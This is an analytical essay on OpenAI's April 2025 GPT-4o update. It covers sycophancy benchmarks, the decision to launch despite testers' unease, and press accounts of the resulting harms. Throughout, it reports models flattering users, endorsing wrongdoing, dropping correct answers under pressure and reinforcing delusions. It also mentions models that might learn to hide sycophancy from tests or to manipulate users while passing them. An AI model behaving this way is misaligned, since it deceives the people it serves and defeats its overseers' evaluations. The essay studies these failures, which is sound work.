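A stricter test sends the model the same request twice, with and without the user's opinion, so that any difference must come from the opinion or from chance. Naveed and Fain did this with requests for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work. When the user added that they really liked the piece, GPT-5.4-mini's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the pairs where a judge saw a difference. When the user said they really disliked it, the figure was 2.2%. This behavior is close to what people complained about in April.

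Another kind of test, such as the SycEval benchmark, challenges a model after it has given a right answer. The model first answers a question about mathematics or medicine. It then faces four kinds of rebuttal, starting with simple disagreement, followed by claims of authority, a justification and finally a citation. The main score is how often the model abandons a correct answer. SycEval counts changes from wrong to right separately, because a model should give way when the user is correct. When Yang and colleagues ran SycEval on three small open models, the finished versions abandoned correct answers 43% to 68% of the time.

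These tests only work for questions with a right answer, but many of the worst replies in April were about personal decisions that have none. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave models descriptions of harmful conduct and counted how often they approved. In one example, an imaginary user proposes to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it. Across 6,560 such statements, 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed the user's action in an average of 47% of the replies that took a clear side. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

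The Reddit test depends on accepting the forum's verdict. Naveed and Fain also used a version that largely avoids this problem by giving a model the same conflict twice, once from each side. If the model clears both people of wrongdoing, its answers contradict each other, no matter how one judges the dispute. GPT-5.4-mini cleared both people in 25% of 1,591 conflicts without special instructions, and in 63% when instructed to agree with the user.

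### Would such a test have caught the April update?

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but he wondered what they would have shown. OpenAI's second post gives no sycophancy scores for the April update or the version before it.

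A fixed pass mark might not have helped much, because models that nobody complains about also score poorly on these benchmarks. Comparing the April update with its predecessor on the same prompts would have been more useful. Ordinary users noticed the difference within days, so a reasonable set of prompts would probably have shown it too.

A poorly designed test could still have missed the change or penalized the wrong behavior. One benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (2025), counts emotional validation as a form of social sycophancy, and found it in 76% of models' replies to people seeking advice, compared with 22% of human replies. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats ordinary warmth as a fault. Deliberately cold replies written for that study passed *ELEPHANT* but mostly failed the study's own measure of whether a reply gives as much validation as the situation deserves. A company that trained a model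 to do well on *ELEPHANT* alone could end up with an unfriendly model that is no more honest. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticizes the field for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

Test results can also depend on how the model is accessed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between GPT-4o and another model playing a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They reached GPT-4o either through ChatGPT or through the API, the connection that software developers and most researchers use. Human graders found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as through ChatGPT. When the team retested the same API model two months later,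 the result had reversed. The two graders were judging subtle behaviour and agreed only moderately, but the gap is a good reason to test the whole product that people use, including its system prompt.

ChatGPT's memory makes testing the whole product even harder. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI would have to invent test users whose histories cover the full range of normal use, which he considered almost impossible to do completely.

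### Does every rule need a test?

After the second post, Adler wrote that he hoped OpenAI would now make sure it had evaluations for every goal in the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wanted a test for everything in the spec that a model might plausibly get wrong. He also wanted OpenAI to hold a big brainstorming session about other ways its models might soon fail. He thought the company kept testing for particular faults instead of looking for worrying behaviour in general.

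OpenAI had written in the post, under the words "Our evals won't catch everything", that it could not predict every issue and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. That is a fair defence when a fault surprises everyone, but OpenAI had named sycophancy in its own rules and discussed it internally, and other researchers had been publishing tests for it since 2022. The company also conceded much of its critics' case, writing that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations behind them. In its first post, it had already promised more evaluations based on the Model Spec.

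Still, the critics' demand is harder to meet than it sounds. Jessica compared the work to whack-a-mole, because each new kind of training feedback might require a company to search the entire model for new faults. She also said that this failure was harder to foresee than it looks in hindsight, since the effects of a change in tone are hard to predict. A model can also pass a test without having learned the rule behind it. Adler himself told Goldman that a company trying to train away sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

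These reasons for limiting trust in a passing score don't justify having no test. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, so it could have listed the rules and noted beside each one whether a test existed and how the new model had scored. The list would have shown that there was no test for sycophancy. The people deciding whether to launch would then have known that good results on other tests were almost no evidence about this rule, and that the testers' unease was the closest thing to evidence they had.

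## Why did OpenAI launch despite its testers' doubts?

The April update had good test results, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI considered whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", then launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it. In its second post, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call".

The post gives little detail about the doubts. It says some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, which "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. That could mean no tester used the word, or nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Employees later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a more specific warning, but in OpenAI's account the decision-makers had only a vague impression to go on.

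A complaint about tone can also be a complaint about sycophancy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 11 April, two weeks before the launch, includes an example in which a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. OpenAI marks one sample reply as a violation because it only praises the poem's vivid details and doesn't mention that the poem ignores the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The reply that OpenAI approves is just as friendly but mentions the pattern and suggests an improvement. A tester who saw many replies like the first might report only that the model seemed to gush.

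But tone is also a matter of taste. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit just after the rollback. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), she acknowledged an internal debate about how much personality was too much. Some users liked the outgoing, emoji-filled style and found it inspiring for brainstorming, while others found it cringeworthy. Someone at OpenAI could easily have taken the testers' doubts as one more opinion in that debate.

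### The case for launching

OpenAI did not set out its reasoning formally, but its account amounts to roughly this argument:

1. If users like an update when they try it, it probably serves them well.
2. Users who tried the April update liked it, and its offline scores were good.
3. The only evidence against the update was an impression that some testers had.
4. An impression should not outweigh good measurements.
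5. Therefore, OpenAI should launch.

There is no reason to doubt the test results, and OpenAI's account supports calling the testers' evidence an impression. But the argument for launching wrongly assumes that an update users like also serves them well. Without that assumption, the measurements have no claim to outweigh the testers' impressions, because they didn't measure what the testers doubted.

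A/B tests can reveal answers that are confusing, slow or obviously wrong, because users tend to dislike them. But the tests are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because flattery wins users' approval.

Research published since the launch shows that people can prefer a model that is no more useful to them. In the experiment with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, Naveed and Fain found that people rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. They also had 198 other people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the versions and revise. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. People may not realise that they rate a model lower when it puts accuracy first. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite on what people want from AI, respondents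 mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs votes from real users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found that conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgements or decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than conversations in general. Where the risk was to the user's beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation. A few users acted on a distorted belief, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief afterwards, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down. The votes applied to whole conversations, and the study could not show how the same users would have rated a more honest reply.

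OpenAI had both trained and judged the April update partly on users' thumbs votes. A good A/B test result therefore showed that the training had produced replies that users rate highly, as OpenAI intended, but not whether that was a good goal.

### How much should the doubts have counted?

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters what the A/B test can detect. Suppose OpenAI develops 100 candidate updates over several years. Ten are much more sycophantic than the model they would replace, and the other 90 are sound. Testers feel uneasy about 6 of the sycophantic candidates. They also feel uneasy about 18 of the sound ones, because they dislike the style or are having a bad day. All 90 sound candidates do well in A/B tests.

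If A/B tests can't detect sycophancy, the 10 sycophantic candidates also get good results. The testers are then uneasy about 24 candidates with good results, and 6 of those, or one in four, are sycophantic.

Now suppose that A/B tests detect sycophancy and eliminate 8 of the 10 sycophantic candidates. The testers would be uneasy about 1.2 of the remaining 2 on average, along with the same 18 sound ones. The chance that a candidate with good results and uneasy testers is sycophantic falls to 1.2 in 19.2, or one in 16.

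Both managers have the same test results and the same uneasy testers, but the one who thinks the A/B test covers sycophancy will estimate the risk at a quarter of its real size.

If a sycophantic model and an honest one would score equally well on all of the hundreds of signals that Lambert described, hundreds of good scores provide no more evidence about sycophancy than one does. Their number would then be no reason to dismiss a few people's unease.

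OpenAI also had reason to expect its testers to disagree with its measurements sometimes, because it describes expert testing as a way to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. If good scores are enough to dismiss the testers' objections, expert testing can only affect a launch when the scores are already bad, which is when OpenAI hardly needs it. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the results of its automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' vibe checks.

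OpenAI could reasonably reply that testers are often wrong. In the example, three out of four of their warnings are false alarms. The real share could be higher or lower, and OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier models or turned out to be right. Without that record, it is hard to judge how much weight their doubts deserved in April. OpenAI's post does not mention anyone consulting such a record before the decision.

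### Why the doubters had to prove their case

When a company adopts a launch-blocking criterion, it decides in advance which results will stop a release. If a safety evaluation then shows that a model gives too much help to malicious users, the staff who ran it do not have to persuade their colleagues that the result matters.

OpenAI had no such criterion for personality. Testers could report that they disliked the April update's personality, but OpenAI had no rule for how to act on those reports. It admitted that its process for reviewing general model behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than the one for the safety risks it tracked. Even bad results on hallucination and deception generally could not stop a launch. OpenAI's promise to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" in future suggests that no one had been required to approve it before.

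The Model Spec sets rules for the model's behavior but doesn't cover what OpenAI's staff should do if they suspect that a candidate model breaks one of those rules.

Georgetown Law points to a related change in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most severe risks. Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI published a new version that removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it would assess before release. Keeping that category would probably not have stopped the April update, since the framework deals with severe harm and OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. But after the change, OpenAI had no check for manipulation that could block a launch, just as it had none for personality.

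When a company has no rule for weighing conflicting evidence, its decision can depend on how someone words the question. OpenAI asked whether it should withhold the update despite the good results, which made launching the default and left the doubters to justify a delay. It could instead have asked whether to change the personality of a product with 500 million weekly users when some of its own experts thought something was wrong and nobody knew what. Given the same evidence, the people who wanted to launch would then have had to justify doing so despite the doubts.

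OpenAI's question also left out some options between launching the update and withholding it. The company could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, run the A/B test for longer, or offered the update to a larger group before releasing it to everyone. In its account, OpenAI does not mention whether anyone suggested these options.

### Was it a reasonable mistake?

Lambert has made the most sympathetic case for the people who decided to launch. He wrote that odd models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one, and that people who look long enough can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. His example was Claude 3.7, which many programmers still considered worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely. AI researchers also build their careers on improving measurable scores,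 so trusting a gut feeling over hundreds of measurements goes against their training. Given how little AI companies know about their own models, he found it in some ways impressive that such failures were not more common.

This explains the decision better than it justifies it. Lambert himself thought OpenAI had got "too deep in the data". He quoted Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who has said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, usually because the company is measuring the wrong thing. This describes the April launch well, though it seems too strong as a general rule, since anecdotes often mislead people. OpenAI had accurately measured how users reacted to the model, but used those reactions to judge what was good for them.

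Zvi Mowshowitz was much less forgiving. He was stunned that OpenAI had not already treated serious doubts about a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. He compared the testers' unease to Chesterton's fence, the principle that you should not remove a fence until you know why it was built. He argued that a company might still decide to release a model that feels wrong, but only after finding out why it feels that way. He would give the expert testers a veto, so that if they collectively thought a model felt off, the people who wanted to launch it would have to persuade them otherwise.

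OpenAI wrote that "some" of its testers had doubts. If most of the others were happy with the model, a veto that testers had to use "collectively", by general agreement, might not have stopped the April update.

### Comparing three rules

OpenAI could have decided in advance what to do when measurements were good but testers had doubts. It could launch anyway, let testers veto the launch, or delay until someone had explained their doubts. The table applies each rule to the 100 invented candidates, assuming that A/B tests cannot detect sycophancy and that one uneasy tester triggers a veto or a delay. It also assumes that an investigation takes a week, finds the fault in 5 of the 6 sycophantic candidates that testers flagged, and clears all the sound ones.

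| Rule | Sycophantic updates released | Sound updates cancelled | Sound updates delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good measurements prevail | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Testers have a veto | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Unexplained doubts delay launch | 5 | 0 | 18 |

Trusting measurements over testers' doubts causes no false alarms or delays. It is the right rule if the measurements cover everything that matters, but it gives no protection against faults they miss.

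The veto prevents the most bad launches, but it would also block three sound updates for every sycophantic one. Some of those sound updates would improve the model's mathematics or coding in ways unrelated to its tone. A veto also gives a small group great power over the personality of a product used worldwide. Lambert suggested that many people at leading AI companies miss some problems because their clever prompts or special versions of the models give them a different experience from the average user's. Some testers might also stop raising concerns if any concern could cancel months of their colleagues' work.

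Delaying the launch prevents almost as many bad releases and loses no sound updates. In the example, 24 candidates wait a week each, which is about five weeks of delay for each bad launch prevented. GPT-4o received about five major updates a year, so OpenAI would have to delay slightly more than one a year by a week.

Delaying the April update by a week would have done little harm, since the previous update was only four weeks old. OpenAI's ability to roll back the update, as it did within days, is a fair argument for launching without the delay, but a rollback could not reverse any decisions users had already made on the new model's advice.

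Delaying a launch until testers' doubts are explained has weaknesses too. Some doubts may never be explained, so the rule needs a time limit and a named person to decide what happens when it runs out. People who are keen to launch may also accept the first harmless explanation they hear, so the rule is only useful if someone tests the explanation. In April, for example, they could already have attributed the doubts to testers disliking the new tone.

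OpenAI could have measured the testers' impression without much delay. It could have collected the prompts that had made them uneasy, run each one through the old and new models, and asked colleagues to compare the replies without knowing which model had produced them. Suppose the colleagues found the new model's reply more flattering in 70 of 100 pairs. If the models were equally flattering, the number would vary by chance around 50 with a standard error of 5, so 70 would be four standard errors above the expected value. OpenAI could then have weighed this result against its other measurements.

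Of these rules, the delay seems best for a product that changes this often. It gives weight to the testers' doubts without assuming the testers are right, and it is close to what Mowshowitz wanted, since his veto would also lapse once someone had persuaded the testers. OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its second post, promising to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. None of these rules would catch the 4 sycophantic candidates in the example that made no tester uneasy, and catching those would take better tests.

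### What OpenAI could have known on 24 April

The warning signs look clearer now than they were at the time because we know how the launch turned out. OpenAI also could not have used much of the research on approval and sycophancy, which came later. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the study of Claude's thumbs votes, and Naveed and Fain's work all appeared between October 2025 and November 2026.

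OpenAI did have earlier research to draw on, including Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study. Williams and Carroll's 2024 work on training with user feedback listed several reasons why users might reward harmful replies, including that people like validation and that bad effects may only appear later. They also found that models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse than before on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even a company with a sycophancy test could therefore get a reassuring score from a harmful model, which is a reason to listen to human testers.

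OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its training, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Two days before the rollout, Crouse described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which people called the existing model relentlessly cheerful and unwilling to challenge even their worst ideas.

OpenAI had also begun work on the kind of test it needed. In February, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that the company was gathering difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the Model Spec, and OpenAI released those prompts publicly. Because one of the principles banned sycophancy, OpenAI probably had at least a few relevant prompts ten weeks before the launch, though they were not part of its launch checks. It has not disclosed whether anyone tried them on the April update.

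According to OpenAI, nobody had yet established at launch that the testers' unease was about sycophancy, or how severe the fault was. Nobody could have predicted which conversations users would post, and the company had little reason to suspect that the separate changes would combine so badly.

OpenAI also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The scale may well have surprised the company, but it must already have known that people used ChatGPT this way. In an example in its Model Spec of 11 April, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI marks the reply assuring him that she will as a violation.

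## Does OpenAI's account match what others have reported?

For about six months, the public knew of the testers' doubts mainly from OpenAI's second post. In November 2025, The New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their account agrees with OpenAI's on the main events but differs on how clearly the testers identified the problem and on several details of the testing and the rollback.

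### What changed between OpenAI's two posts

In its first post, OpenAI blamed only its reliance on short-term feedback, and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The post did not mention anyone at the company noticing a problem before launch. Three days later, OpenAI still blamed user feedback, but it added other causes in training and admitted that it had overridden its testers.

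OpenAI also changed how it described its use of thumbs votes. In the first post, it listed the votes among the signals it uses to teach its models, as if this were routine. In the second, it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had used the votes differently before, for example to pick sample replies for fine-tuning. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI first began rewarding a model for votes in April or expanded something it already did.

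OpenAI staff who spoke publicly that week repeated the company's first explanation. VentureBeat reported that Will Depue, a member of the technical staff, blamed short-term feedback, and that Joanne Jang said it was a mistake to give that feedback too much weight. Jang led Model Behavior, the team that had raised doubts about the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. VentureBeat's report of her question-and-answer session does not mention those doubts.

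### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries begin their account in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed on the record that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI did not mention the emails in either post.

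For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version known inside the company as HH clearly won. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

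The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. A member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team also created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway. By that Sunday, the company had decided to replace HH with GG, the version from late March.

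| Point | OpenAI's posts | Employees and press | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was sycophancy named before launch? | Not "explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | Staff had a Slack channel about it | Possibly, depending on the channel's date |
| Order of the tests | Expert testing listed before the A/B test | Vibe check came after the A/B tests | Not necessarily |
| Return visits | "Usage patterns" were one measure | Users returned to HH more often | No, the press is more specific |
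| Cause in training | Several changes combined | Too much weight on what users liked | No, they differ in detail |
| Version restored | The "previous" one | March 2025 in most reports, November 2024 in one | Press reports conflict with each other |

### Had anyone named sycophancy?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say when the team created the Slack channel. They mention it after the vibe check and before the release, which suggests that Model Behavior tried HH, recognised the fault and set up a place to discuss it, all before launch. If so, OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy would be misleading and true only in a narrow sense, perhaps that nobody had used the word in a formal test report.

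But the team could have created the channel earlier, to discuss GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk for a while. The team could also have created the channel after users began complaining. The two accounts are compatible in either case. Slack keeps the date of every channel and message, so OpenAI could say when the channel was created without publishing any of the discussion.

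Whether the testers used the word "sycophancy" may matter less than what they described. If they told the people deciding on the launch that HH validated users in over-the-top language, they described sycophancy without naming it. But the employee spoke to reporters months later, when HH's problem was widely known, and people often remember a vague worry as more precise once they know how things turned out.

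Some retellings go further than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times investigation, says the team warned against the release and management approved it to prioritise engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported only that the team said HH felt off and that "performance metrics won out over vibes". The team may have disliked the model without asking anyone to stop the launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", an instruction OpenAI did not mention.

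### The order of the tests

OpenAI listed expert testing before A/B tests when describing its usual process, but it did not say that every model goes through them in that order. It also wrote that its experts spend significant time with each new model before launch, so they may have used HH both before and after the A/B test. By OpenAI's description, the people who made the launch decision had the results of both the expert testing and the A/B test.

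The order could still have affected how decision-makers heard the doubts. If Model Behavior raised its concerns before the A/B tests, good results might have seemed to resolve them. If it raised them afterwards, it was objecting to a version that had already beaten the other candidates, and holding the launch would have meant giving that version up.

Another difference in how the two accounts describe the testing may be more important. OpenAI wrote that it combines many small changes into "a single updated model" and evaluates that for launch. The Times reported that OpenAI tried several candidates on users and that HH did best. Choosing the version users like best can itself favour flattery, even if nobody intends it.

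Suppose OpenAI tests five candidates, and users' approval of each is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery. Suppose also that usefulness and flattery vary independently between candidates, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's approval is about

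1.16 × 1.41 ≈ 1.64

above average. Half of that lead comes from usefulness and half from flattery. The winner is therefore about 0.82 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate, as well as more useful by the same amount.

These numbers are invented, and the real candidates may have differed very little in how much they flattered users. But if the Times account is right, users' approval influenced the April update twice, when OpenAI trained the candidates and again when it picked one. In its second post, OpenAI discussed only the effect on training.

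### How much did return visits count?

OpenAI attributed the launch to "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". A higher rate of users returning to ChatGPT is one such signal, so the employees' account is consistent with OpenAI's post and more specific. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

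In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) of The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's shift toward training on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They reported that the shift had also significantly raised engagement on internal dashboards that tracked daily active users.

Users returned more often with HH, but they also preferred its replies, so this evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI launched HH because it brought people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report how much the return rate rose. To judge how much the increase mattered to the decision, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have released a version that users liked as much as HH but returned to no more often than before.

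The return rate raises a problem for OpenAI's first explanation, though. The company blamed short-term feedback and promised to look more at long-term satisfaction. Next-day return is a somewhat longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did well on it too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more inclined to return to the chatbot that told them they were right. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may therefore not be enough to detect sycophancy, unless the period is long enough for people to tire of the praise or regret the advice.

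### What went wrong in training

All the accounts attribute the sycophancy to training on what users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the teams who examined HH after the rollout found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The reporters did not mention memory or fresher data as causes. OpenAI's explanation is more complicated, with several changes combining to weaken the primary reward signal, but user feedback is central to it too. The newspaper version seems to simplify OpenAI's explanation for general readers rather than contradict it.

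*Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a February 2026 Journal article republished by To Vima, reports another possible source of flattery. It cites people involved in GPT-4o's training, who said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' choices. In its second post, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side comparisons only as a way to judge a finished candidate.

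If OpenAI trained earlier updates on these choices, flattery could have built up over several versions before the company added the thumbs signal in April. That would help explain why users were already complaining about the March version. But the Journal did not specify which updates used the comparisons. OpenAI's description of its reward signals is also general enough to include them, since OpenAI says it considers whether users like an answer.

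### Which version did OpenAI restore?

OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to the "previous GPT‑4o version", and wrote in its release notes only that it had "reverted the most recent update". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as GG, from late March, and the Journal also reported that it was a March version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

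OpenAI is much more likely to have restored the March version than the November one. It had updated GPT-4o on 27 March, so undoing only the most recent update would bring that version back. The November date may come from how OpenAI labels its models. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the March announcement. In it, the company offered developers the new version under the general name "chatgpt-4o-latest" and promised a dated one later. A writer looking for the last version with a date in its name could easily have chosen November's.

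GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. In its first post, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior", which may well have been true compared with HH. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's complaint about the "last couple of" updates also covered GG, and the Journal reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. According to the Times investigation, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

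So OpenAI made a second decision that week, to keep a somewhat sycophantic model for the sake of its other abilities. This time it must have known about the problem, because its chief executive had just described it in public. Choosing GG was defensible, since people had already used it for four weeks and OpenAI could restore it quickly. But OpenAI did not tell users about this trade-off in either post.

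### How far to trust each account

OpenAI's second post is most believable where it embarrasses the company, which had little to gain by inventing doubts among its testers or admitting that it had no launch test for sycophancy. The company's claims that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy and that it had expected the update to be subtle deserve more caution because they make the decision look more excusable, though they may still be true. OpenAI published the post within a week of the rollback, when memories were fresh, but it called its diagnosis of the training an "early assessment".

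The employees' account has different weaknesses. Many spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, so readers can't judge what each person saw or whether they had a grievance. Others spoke with OpenAI's approval. Someone from Model Behavior might also want people to know that the team had been right.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the number of sources for some of their claims. They cite four employees for HH's success in the A/B tests, three for the Slack channel, and one for the team's view that HH felt off. That last claim is still among the best supported in the article because OpenAI had already published almost the same thing. The three employees' accounts are good evidence that the Slack channel existed but weaker evidence of when it began, since the article gives no date that they could have agreed on.

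The reporters do not say how many sources supported their statement that metrics won out over vibes, so it may be their own summary of what they heard. Turley recalled the rush to fix HH, but the quoted remarks from him, Kwon and Wong do not cover the Slack channel or the decision to launch. The two former employees named in the article, Steven Adler and Gretchen Krueger, talked about OpenAI's earlier debates over chatbot companions.

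The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and the Journal's owner, News Corp, licenses content to the company. Neither fact is a reason to dismiss the reporting, and the two papers agree that the main cause was in training and that OpenAI returned to a March version.

### What OpenAI and the press have not disclosed

OpenAI's two posts and the Times and Journal articles leave out most of what one would need to reconstruct the decision:

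- **The A/B test.** How many users took part, how long it lasted, how strongly they preferred HH and how much more often they returned.
- **The other candidates.** How many there were, and whether a less flattering one did nearly as well.
- **The decision-makers.** OpenAI wrote that "we" decided. Turley oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that he, Altman or anyone else gave the final approval.
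- **The objections.** How many people tested HH, how many had doubts, what exactly they reported and whether anyone asked for a delay.
- **The written record.** OpenAI has not published any message, test report or minutes from before the launch, or said whether anyone wrote down the reasons for going ahead.
- **The choice of GG.** Who approved it, and whether anyone measured its sycophancy before restoring it.

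Some of this may yet come out through lawsuits or the subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served on OpenAI in June 2026. The subpoena demands records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Messages and test results from April 2025 would be better evidence of what the testers said than OpenAI's summary or interviews given months later.

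## What harm followed, and how much can be traced to this update?

Journalists, lawyers and state officials have linked GPT-4o to delusions, hospital stays and deaths. Their accounts often do not distinguish between OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, the sycophancy of several later versions with the same name, and the April 2025 update, which was live for only a few days. Even well-documented harm from GPT-4o may therefore have nothing to do with the April update.

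### Counting the crises

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and convinced a mother in Maine of nothing less strange when it said she was able to contact otherworldly spirits. The reporters describe people who used ChatGPT for hours every day throughout the spring and summer of 2025.

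Reporters can count only the cases they hear about, so the true number may be much higher. Some of these people might have become ill even without ChatGPT. The article gives no dates for most of the crises, but the April update may account for only a few of them. If 50 crises had occurred at an even rate over the 184 days from March to August, one or two would have fallen in the update's five days. To account for a quarter of them, the update would have had to set off crises at about 12 times the rate of the other versions.

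This estimate does not include delayed effects. Someone could have formed a false belief during the last weekend of April and reached a crisis in June, after weeks of encouragement from the version that OpenAI restored.

OpenAI has much better data than any reporter, but in April its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search for signs of self-harm or distress. The company analysed a sample of conversations for such signs only after it released GPT-5 in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

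These are estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble, whatever the cause. Among 800 million people, many would have symptoms of psychosis or mania even if chatbots did not exist. But mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. None of these figures measures the effect of the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months before it released GPT-5.

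If OpenAI still has enough conversations from that spring, it could run the same analysis on the weeks before, during and after the update. If the usual rate was 0.07% and the update raised it to 0.10%, OpenAI would need to sample about 170,000 users from each period, a tiny share of ChatGPT's weekly users, to detect the increase at three standard errors.

### What controlled studies can show

Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiment, published in *Science*, is the best evidence that sycophantic replies change people. Participants were surer they were right in a conflict, and less willing to repair the relationship, when a chatbot endorsed them than when it disapproved. If one short conversation can do this, five days was enough time for the April update to make many quarrels harder to resolve.

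But the same study found that models, including GPT-4o, often side with users who are in the wrong. Many people would have received a similar answer from the previous version, so the April update is responsible only for any harm beyond what that version would have caused. The experiment measured people's beliefs and intentions, and did not test whether flattery can cause delusions or self-harm.

OpenAI had earlier evidence about emotional dependence. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, this pattern existed months before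 the April update.

### Did the rollback remove the problem?

Altman had complained about the "last couple of" updates, but OpenAI withdrew only the latest one and returned users to the March version.

Kirgis and colleagues later simulated conversations using 14 opening messages about conspiracies, pseudoscience, and signs of psychosis or mania from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5, weighted by severity. In one conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake internal denial.

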